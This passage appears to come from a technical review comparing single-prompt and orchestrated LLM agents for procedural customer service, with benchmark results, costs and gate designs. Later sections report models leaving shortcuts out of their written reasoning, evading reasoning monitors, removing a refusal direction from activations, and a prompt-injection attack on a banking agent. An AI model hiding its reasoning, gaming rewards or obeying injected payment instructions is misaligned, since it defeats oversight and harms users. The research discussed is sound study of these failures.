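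The strongest agent also gained the least on the airline tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.72 alone to 0.78 with the verifier, a difference of three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 0.48 to 0.68. Each agent's verifier came from its own model family. GPT 5.4 is several releases behind the strongest models of December 2026, so those models could gain even less.

### Code or a model call at the fork

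The orchestrators also choose branches differently. The one that helped in JourneyBench evaluates conditions in code, while the one that hurt in the Dennis study uses a model to evaluate them, and each call to the model can introduce an error.

*STAGE* (2026) tests this difference almost in isolation. Its agents work through a fixed graph, and a program normally chooses the next node. When the model chose the next node itself from the whole graph, with everything else unchanged, including the instructions for each node, the share of tasks it got right in all three attempts fell by 12 to 56 percentage points across four comparisons. The models were comparatively cheap, so a leading model would probably lose less.

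*STAGE* also found that agents did worse when each node received the full policy instead of only the part it needed. At least for cheaper models, this contradicts the argument that showing a model one step at a time fragments its reasoning.

Using a model call to choose a branch is not inherently a problem, though. Kang and colleagues use a model call, the verifier, for every judgement about whether the agent has satisfied a step. The verifier receives the policy, the full graph, the conversation and its stored position, and it counts a fact as established only if a tool result confirms it, whereas the Dennis orchestrator chooses among a few exits based on the conversation so far.

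Code can still go wrong if it is misinformed about what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues used a model call to match requests to steps, and it was right almost every time on their standard wordings. When another model rephrased all the requests, the matching was still right on 97.6% of turns, or about one mistake per 44-turn episode. But success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate, and from 92% to 58% with the directive alone. Agents with only the transcript or the checklist did no worse than before, because they weren't being given confident but wrong instructions. Any advantage a staged agent shows on scripted requests is likely to shrink with real customers.

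### Tools that can fail

The Dennis experiment had no database, booking system or policy record outside the conversation, so the agent could not make a call that the procedure forbade. In one conversation that the paper prints as a success, the customer gives a name and policy number, and the single-prompt agent answers that it has "confirmed your information" and that the customer has premium cover. The agent had no record to check, but the judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for completing the procedure.

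The results of Dennis and Balaji conflict much less than they appear to. In JourneyBench, where tools returned results, GPT-4o scored the same with and without an orchestrator as long as every tool worked. The orchestrator did better when a tool failed or a detail was missing, and the Dennis experiment has no tools that could fail. If an orchestrator doesn't help in ordinary conversations, and its extra model call at each decision point introduces new mistakes, it should score lower on a test made up only of ordinary conversations.

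Results on real policies suggest that a gate's benefit depends on how often the model breaks rules that code can check, which the model's size alone doesn't predict. When Zhang and colleagues put their gate in front of the tools in τ²-bench's airline tasks, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B gained nothing, because it rarely attempted the changes that the gate forbids.

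The gate can also make performance worse. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to notice from free text that it is time to do something it planned earlier, the larger model scored 0.77 when it could see the record without a gate and 0.70 to 0.72 with one. When a gate enforced the matching call's judgement, the smaller model scored 0.55, below the 0.63 it scored with only the transcript. Much of the work that gate refused was actually due.

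### What each score leaves out

JourneyBench scores agents by an exact match of tool calls, which penalizes the typical faults of single prompts, whereas Dennis and colleagues use a model to judge the transcript, which penalizes the typical faults of orchestrators. The judge's prompt, as printed in their paper, describes the five criteria but does not list the steps of the procedure, so an agent that skips a required question can still score well if it ends the conversation tidily. JourneyBench would catch a skipped tool call, but it does not penalize asking the customer the same question three times, a fault that Dennis and colleagues saw in their orchestrated agent.

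Kang and colleagues show that an agent can reach the correct outcome without following the required procedure. Two of the researchers wrote out the order of steps that the telecoms policy requires and checked the conversations that had ended with the correct outcome against it. GPT 5.4 working alone had followed every applicable step in only 35% of these conversations, compared with 63% with the verifier. Across all 160 conversations, the agent got both the outcome and the steps right 17.5% of the time alone and 56.2% of the time with the verifier.

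The order of steps matters most to a business with legal duties. A customer who gets the right refund may not care that the agent confirmed the purchase date last, but a lender has to show that it assessed the risk before approving a loan. Checking the order of steps in the conversations from the Dennis experiment could show whether the single prompt still leads on this measure.

The presence of tools that can fail explains more than the other three factors do, since the GPT models in JourneyBench showed both patterns within a single experiment. Model strength comes second. The choice between code and a model call clearly matters for cheaper models. The scoring method probably affects the size of the gaps more than their direction.

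### Writing the whole plan in advance

A newer paper, *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tests how far a model can plan before it acts, which is closer to sense-plan-act in robotics. It uses 650 office procedures that span tools such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Sheets, with 3,220 variations in their inputs and conditions. It compares two designs, neither of which has a customer taking part. In one, the model writes a complete workflow, with its branches and loops, and a program then runs it without calling the model again. In the other, the model chooses one tool call, sees the result and chooses the next.

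Working step by step was more accurate than writing the workflow in advance for every model. The score averages how closely the agent's actions match a reference run and whether they change the right records. Step-by-step work led by 40.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking, and 8.5 with Claude Opus 5 Thinking. The gap does not always narrow with newer models. For GLM, it widened slightly from version 4.5 to version 5.2. Neither design is dependable yet. Even the workflows that Claude Opus 5 Thinking wrote in advance produced fully correct effects and output only 32% of the time.

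Liu and colleagues let models revise their workflows after seeing them run, and for three models they traced where the improvement came from. About 93% of it came from fixing workflows that had been invalid from the start, mostly because they passed a tool the wrong kind of value or referred wrongly to an earlier result. An ordinary validator could have found these errors without running the workflows, and giving the models only the validator's messages recovered three quarters of the improvement. Gat's account of sense-plan-act would suggest a different main cause, that the world changed after the robot made its plan.

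This is evidence against having a model write a procedure and running it unchecked. It has little bearing on the orchestrators in the other studies, because people had checked their graphs beforehand and the orchestrators still call the model at every turn to talk to the customer.

### Cost and delay

Putting the procedure in the prompt means sending it again with every call, while an orchestrator sends short instructions but may make more calls. Dennis and colleagues measured both effects, and each cell gives the single prompt first:

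| Per conversation | Travel booking | Zoom support | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 8.7 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
| Tokens | 27,687 / 17,645 | 21,429 / 12,517 | 68,132 / 42,876 |
| Cost | $0.103 / $0.077 | $0.076 / $0.054 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

The orchestrator is about a quarter cheaper but fails more often, so the better choice depends on what a failure costs. In travel booking, the single prompt costs 2.6 cents more per conversation and avoids 12.5 failures per hundred conversations, or about 21 cents per failure avoided. The figure is 26 cents for Zoom support and 41 cents for insurance. A failed conversation that ends with a call to a human agent costs far more than any of these amounts. The cost estimates also seem to assume full price for every repeated token. Model providers often discount an opening passage that stays the same from call to call, which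 would favour the single prompt further.

The insurance conversations also took 26 turns to settle the claim with the orchestrator, compared with 19 without it, and the orchestrator requires an extra model call at each fork.

Branching by code avoids an extra model call, so an orchestrator like the one in JourneyBench should shorten prompts without adding delay. Balaji and colleagues left out agents that write a plan before each action because such agents were too slow for live customer support. Their design handles more than 6,000 real calls a day for Observe.AI's clients, so it is fast enough to use. That volume doesn't show that it follows procedures better than a single prompt would on those calls.

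Kang and colleagues' verifier adds about $0.40 to each conversation, almost twice what the whole insurance conversation cost with the procedure in the prompt. In *AgentOrch*, working step by step took 23 times as many model calls per procedure and 3.6 times as many generated tokens as planning ahead, averaged over three models. A company that runs the same simple procedure thousands of times might therefore accept a less accurate workflow planned in advance and have somebody correct it once.

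### Who ran the tests

Several of these teams have a stake in the answer. Observe.AI runs the orchestrated design that won in JourneyBench. Most of the Dennis team works at the company i14, and their proposed small tuned models compete with orchestrators. *AgentOrch* has several authors from Workato, which sells workflow automation software, although the paper's main result goes against workflows written in advance. Garcia and colleagues built their agent for a robot at Tekniker, a research centre in the Basque Country.

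Each team also built the design that lost, and a supporter of that design would have built it differently. The Dennis orchestrator does not store the customer's details, such as the destination or travel dates, in separate fields. The single prompt in JourneyBench offers the model every tool at once and urges it to do what the user requests. None of this suggests that anyone distorted the results, and the papers report findings that count against their own conclusions.

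### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would give one leading model and one small model the same procedure, with working tools and a real database, in five versions:

- the whole procedure in the prompt
- the whole procedure in the prompt, with an outside program marking the current step
- the whole procedure in the prompt, with a gate that refuses forbidden tool calls
- an orchestrator that shows one step at a time and branches by code wherever a tool result or stored value can decide
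- the same orchestrator with a model call at every fork

Comparing the second version with the fourth would show whether hiding the rest of the procedure reduces reliability. Comparing the last two would isolate how much reliability is lost by branching with a model call. The gate would show how much of an orchestrator's advantage comes simply from making some actions impossible.

The test should include four kinds of conversation: those that go smoothly, those where a tool fails, those where details are missing, and those where customers depart from the procedure in their own words. Scores should cover the final state of the database, the order of the required steps, and how often the agent asked for information it already had. If one version succeeds 90% of the time and another 95%, telling them apart reliably takes about 435 conversations of each kind per version. For five versions, four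 kinds of conversation and two models, that comes to about 17,400 conversations, or roughly $1,700 to $7,000 at 10 to 40 cents each. Supporters of each design should write and tune their own version before anyone sees the test conversations.

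## What can be inspected, guaranteed and corrected in each design

Success rates measure how often a company's agent goes wrong, but not what the company can do afterward. If an agent refunds a customer who had no right to a refund, the company will want to find out why, make sure it can't happen again, and repair the agent without breaking anything else. A design can make one of these possible without the others, although people who praise a design as "interpretable and controllable" tend to mean all three.

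Inspection here means that a person can find out which facts led to an action, in the sense that the agent would have acted differently if those facts had been different. A guarantee means that nothing a user types can make the agent take a forbidden action. Correction means that a developer can remove a fault and know what else the change affects.

### What a recorded state gives

In JourneyBench's loan procedure, the branch after the risk assessment depends only on `riskLevel`, so a record showing `riskLevel = high` is enough to explain which branch was taken. A reviewer can confirm this by changing the value and running the rule again. The developer can also have code refuse every approval while the level is high, regardless of what the applicant argues.

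Correction works in a similar way. If the lender adds a "borderline" level, the developer edits one condition, runs the old and new rules on every stored state, and lists every decision that differs. The rules are deterministic, so the list is complete for those states. But the comparison covers only one turn at a time. If the edit changes the question an applicant gets, the applicant's answer would also change, and the stored states after that point would no longer apply.

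All of this assumes that the state is right. If an agent enters the example credit score from a tool's description instead of the customer's own, as some did in JourneyBench, the record will show a rule applied correctly to the wrong score. An auditor would have to compare the record with what the customer said to find the error. Detection is also only partly recorded. The robot-teaching agent's log can show that the language model read "I'm done" as "end series", but not why.

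The strength of a guarantee enforced by code depends on which component can set the values the code checks. Suppose code permits refunds only when a field called `verified` is true. If a language model sets that field after reading the conversation, a persuasive customer may talk it into allowing the refund. If only the identity-check tool can set the field, the customer can't get a refund by persuading the model. The receipts that Zhang and colleagues require before code marks a step as done serve the same purpose.

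Genie also doesn't guarantee that its replies follow the program's decisions. Only an instruction in the prompt restricts the model to the acts the program chose, so the agent could still promise a refund that appears nowhere in the state. Prewritten replies would prevent this but make the conversation stiffer.

### From a flowchart to guardrail code

Many staged systems hand some of their decisions back to a language model, which weakens these properties. Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *CoDial*, measured how often this happens. They start from a dialogue flow, a graph that a subject expert can draw. Some of its nodes request details, some call outside functions, and some give the user information from a template. The edges between nodes can carry conditions in plain language. GPT-4o turns the graph into a program in Colang, the language of the NeMo Guardrails framework. On each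 turn, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the message calls for something the agent can do at any point, such as returning a greeting.
2. It has a language model reread the conversation and extract a value for every slot.
3. If a slot has changed, it clears every result that depended on the old value, so that a search with a new price limit runs again.
4. It works through nested if-statements, one for each node, to find the next action.
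5. If no action results, the model picks one from the full list.

The main test was STAR, a set of recorded conversations covering 24 tasks, in which the person playing the agent had a flowchart to follow. CoDial chose the same action as that person 60.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the best earlier system that had not seen similar flowcharts. That system put the flowchart in a prompt and let a model choose. Removing the if-statements from CoDial and having its model choose from the flow and the extracted slots lowered accuracy to 47.0%. The model was GPT-4o-mini, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. AnyTOD, an older system with a handwritten policy program, reached 68.0%, but it had trained on similar tasks.

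Shayanfar and colleagues call CoDial interpretable by design, which is true of the actions its code selects. But the model picked 25% of all actions in step 5, and its choices matched the human's only 52.1% of the time. For those actions, the program lets a reader see only that no rule applied. The model also judges any plain-language condition on an edge, so some of the coded choices also depend on a judgement that nobody can inspect.

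Having separate stages makes it easier to find where errors come from. Shayanfar and colleagues gave CoDial the correct conversation states on MultiWOZ and ran the rest of the system as usual. The share of conversations in which it gave every requested detail rose from 54.6% to 75.3%. So wrong states caused a little under half of the shortfall, and the rules, flowcharts or replies caused the rest. On STAR, better states raised accuracy by only 2.8 points, but the STAR test already resets the state after every turn to approximate the human's, so errors had little chance to build up.

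They also tried several ways of correcting the system:

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People edited the flowcharts | right action, STAR | 51.1% | 60.1% |
| A model revised the generated code, following three standing instructions | right action, STAR | 57.3% | 60.1% |
| People edited the slot prompts for tourist attractions | offered a correct place, MultiWOZ | 76.6% | 80.4% |
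| | gave every requested detail, MultiWOZ | 54.6% | 57.9% |
| A model rewrote the slot prompts | offered a correct place, MultiWOZ | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| | gave every requested detail, MultiWOZ | 54.6% | 57.2% |

The largest gain came from the flowcharts, which a non-programmer can edit, though some of the edits brought the charts closer to the recorded conversations used in the test. In detection, the stage that still runs on prompts, automatic prompt rewriting improved one measure and worsened another, the kind of side effect that staged designs are supposed to limit. Shayanfar and colleagues did not test whether editing one rule leaves the agent's other behaviour unchanged.

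Three people who had never seen CoDial compared it with SAM, an older neural system, on 50 turns. They rated CoDial 4.27 out of 5 for ease of understanding and SAM 2.46. They didn't have to find a fault in the program or predict what an edit would do, so the study measures how clear the system seems more than how well people can control it.

### A prompt is also readable and editable

Supporters of single-model generation can answer that a procedure in a prompt is easier to read than Colang and takes a minute to change. *ARDena* (Borozan and Matijević, 2026) describes a talking avatar on a laptop whose rules can change even while it is running. The avatar uses OpenAI's real-time speech models. Its prompt has a fixed layer, with the agent's identity, its general rules and what it knows about the user, and a "scenario" layer with the current task and its constraints. A program rebuilds the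 whole prompt on every turn, so a new scenario takes effect at the next reply. The system recognises the user through the camera and loads that person's scenario.

Borozan and Matijević tested four scenarios: arithmetic tutoring, Croatian lessons, collaborative storytelling and free conversation. The simulated lessons included wrong answers and attempts to change the subject. The agent followed every scenario, and the median reply started 2.73 seconds after the user stopped speaking. They do not report how many times they ran each scenario, and they acknowledge that a prompt gives no formal guarantee. The old conversation stays in the input after the agent switches scenarios. Language models sometimes return to values that a user has replaced, so an agent that moves from a quiz to a story might keep quizzing. The tests did not measure this.

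A prompt is easy to edit, but the effects of an edit are hard to predict by reading it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single sentence in the instructions doubled DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate. With a rule-based planner, a developer can run the old and new rules on stored states. A prompt has no equivalent test, so the developer has to run new conversations and count the failures. To be 95% confident that an edit causes a particular fault in no more than 1% of conversations, the developer needs about 300 conversations in a row without that fault, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

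A prompt also shows only what the developer asked for. It can't explain why the model approved a particular refund.

### Asking the model to write out its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can store this text beside each action as an explanation. The text can be persuasive without being faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors led to it.

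To test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint very probably caused the change, and the reasoning should mention it. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, the kind an angry customer supplies. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an operator who stores only the replies misses most of them.

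These rates are rough because different ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 points apart. Multiple-choice questions also differ from customer service, but a service agent can go wrong in the same way. For example, a customer might mention that a colleague has already approved the refund, and the agent might grant it while citing only the returns policy in its reasoning.

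Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts out of its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. Vocabulary associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google had removed the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

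A company that tunes its own service agent could make the same mistake by penalizing any reasoning that mentions skipping an identity check. The agent might then learn to skip the check without mentioning it. A program's log of its own decisions doesn't have this weakness, because training the model doesn't change the program.

Even honest reasoning may not show which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small Qwen models after each step of a maths solution, let them finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model paused twice to look for a mistake, in almost identical steps. The first made no difference to the outcome, but the second raised the chance of the model's eventual answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the important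 steps by reading the solutions did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

Du and colleagues also found fewer influential reasoning steps on easier problems. Most customer-service decisions are easy for a current model, so an auditor may learn least from the reasoning in ordinary cases.

Their method could be adapted to inspect a single model. An auditor could delete one message from the conversation, have the model decide again many times, and see whether the decision changes. Testing each of 20 messages with 50 attempts would take 1,000 model calls to explain one decision, compared with one lookup of a stored field. The test would also measure what matters to the current version of the model, which may not be the version that made the original decision.

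Written reasoning can still help a person notice a problem, but the model may not act on what it wrote. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tracks cases in which a model names a risk in its reasoning and makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Similarly, the booking agent noted that a delivery was "already marked DONE" and then booked it again.

Developers also cannot count on a model's written reasoning staying as informative as it is now. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fortune* that some safety experts also fear the model's new "looped" internal design will hasten the point at which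 people can no longer monitor AI agents' reasoning.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, instead of relying on what it writes. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that records activations from chosen layers during a conversation and sorts them by turn and token. A researcher can then compare the turn where an agent refused a request with the turn where it gave in.

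The toolkit can also change the activations. Researchers have found that some behaviours correspond to a direction in the space of activations. If $x$ is the activation and $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, then

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

removes the part of $x$ that lies along it, and the model continues from $x'$. Adding the vector instead encourages the behaviour. Burdisso and colleagues demonstrate this with refusal. Without that direction, the model answers dangerous requests that it would normally turn down.

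*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools* (2026) comes closer to the decisions that matter in customer service. It identifies a direction that influences whether a model calls a tool, and the same direction works across different tools and subjects. If a developer could read this direction reliably, it might give warning that an agent is about to act, but it would not show whether the agent's reason is bad.

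These methods offer some insight and control, but no guarantee. They need access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on most rented commercial models. Removing a direction also affects every turn on which the developer applies the change, so fixing one bad refusal could weaken appropriate ones.

SDialog's call-centre test shows why somebody might want such tools. Burdisso and colleagues gave Qwen3 models of four sizes a support job in which the agent had to verify the customer's account before changing an address. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, asked for verification in every conversation that needed it, but called the tools in the required order in only 56% of them. The 8-billion-parameter model asked in 97% and got the order right in 83%. A simple program exposed the problem by checking the order of the tool calls, whereas someone reading the transcripts would have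 preferred the larger model. The test did not use the activation tools.

### Checking only the tool calls

That kind of check can also run before the tool call. In this design, one language model conducts the whole conversation, with the procedure in its prompt, and code examines each tool call that would change something. The design uses the gate that Zhang and colleagues put in front of their agent, but not their stored project state.

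Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, explain why such a check is needed. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the cancellation tool cancels any booking that exists, whether or not the policy allows it. When GPT-4o-mini failed a task, 78% of the time the final database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. The transcript looked fine, so an operator would have had no reason to look further. Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks, each a function of the tool's name, the details in the call and the current database:

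$$g(\text{tool}, \text{details}, \text{database}) \to \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

If a check rejects the call, the tool does not run and the agent receives the reason, so it can try something else. With these checks, the share of tasks completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs produced nearly the same gain. GPT-5.2's completion rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was small and Reddy and colleagues have not repeated it. The checks added little in a retail setting where the tools already refused forbidden changes.

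Nearly all of the improvement came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another check was right only 5% of the time. Code enforces a rule whether or not the rule is good. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the same point about its own rules, which it treats as a specification to test and not as proof that the policy is complete. The guarantee also fails in Reddy and colleagues' system when a check crashes. They let the call go through so that a bug would not block legitimate work, but a bank would probably choose to block the call.

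*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to extract the checks from the written policy, because writing them by hand takes effort. The raw rules were often unusable. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. The extracted rules also required the customer's confirmation before eight tools that only look things up. An automatic check against the list of tools repaired or rejected 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. With the remaining rules in force, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail ones. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own output.

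Rules like these are also easier to correct safely than a prompt. Yu, Kim and Choi replay them over old conversations to find any that would have refused calls in tasks the agent got right. In the domain they used for development, they found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of such calls to one tool. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports a similar result for code that a model writes to check calls. The model revised the code once after seeing a sample of the calls the code had flagged, and false alarms on new airline tasks fell from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct calls.

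A rule that works on average can still fail a particular customer. In a banking test, attackers hid instructions to send them money in documents that the agent read. Without a gate on payments, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. With a gate that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, none did. But the gate also refused a legitimate payment, because the account number appeared only in the bill the user had asked the agent to pay. In 8 of 288 runs, the attack did get the agent to pay someone the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

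Some policies depend on what people said, so checking the database isn't enough to enforce them. For example, a cancellation may be allowed only after the customer has accepted the fee. *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore has a second language model read the whole conversation before each change and decide whether to allow it. This covers more of the policy, but it again relies on a model's judgement, so compliance is no longer guaranteed. When Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt this design, their simulations took 74% longer, while their own gate decides in microseconds.

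A single language model with coded checks offers the same guarantee as a sense-plan-act design for any rule that code can test against trustworthy facts. Those rules can also be corrected in code, but a change to the prompt still has to be tested in new conversations. Much less can be inspected than in a sense-plan-act design. The checks record exactly why they refused a call, but the model's reasons for attempting it, or for choosing one permitted action over another, can't be inspected.

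The checks also don't cover the agent's words, and Yu, Kim and Choi put rules about what an agent may say outside the scope of their system. A gate can block the refund, but the agent can still tell the customer that the money is on its way.
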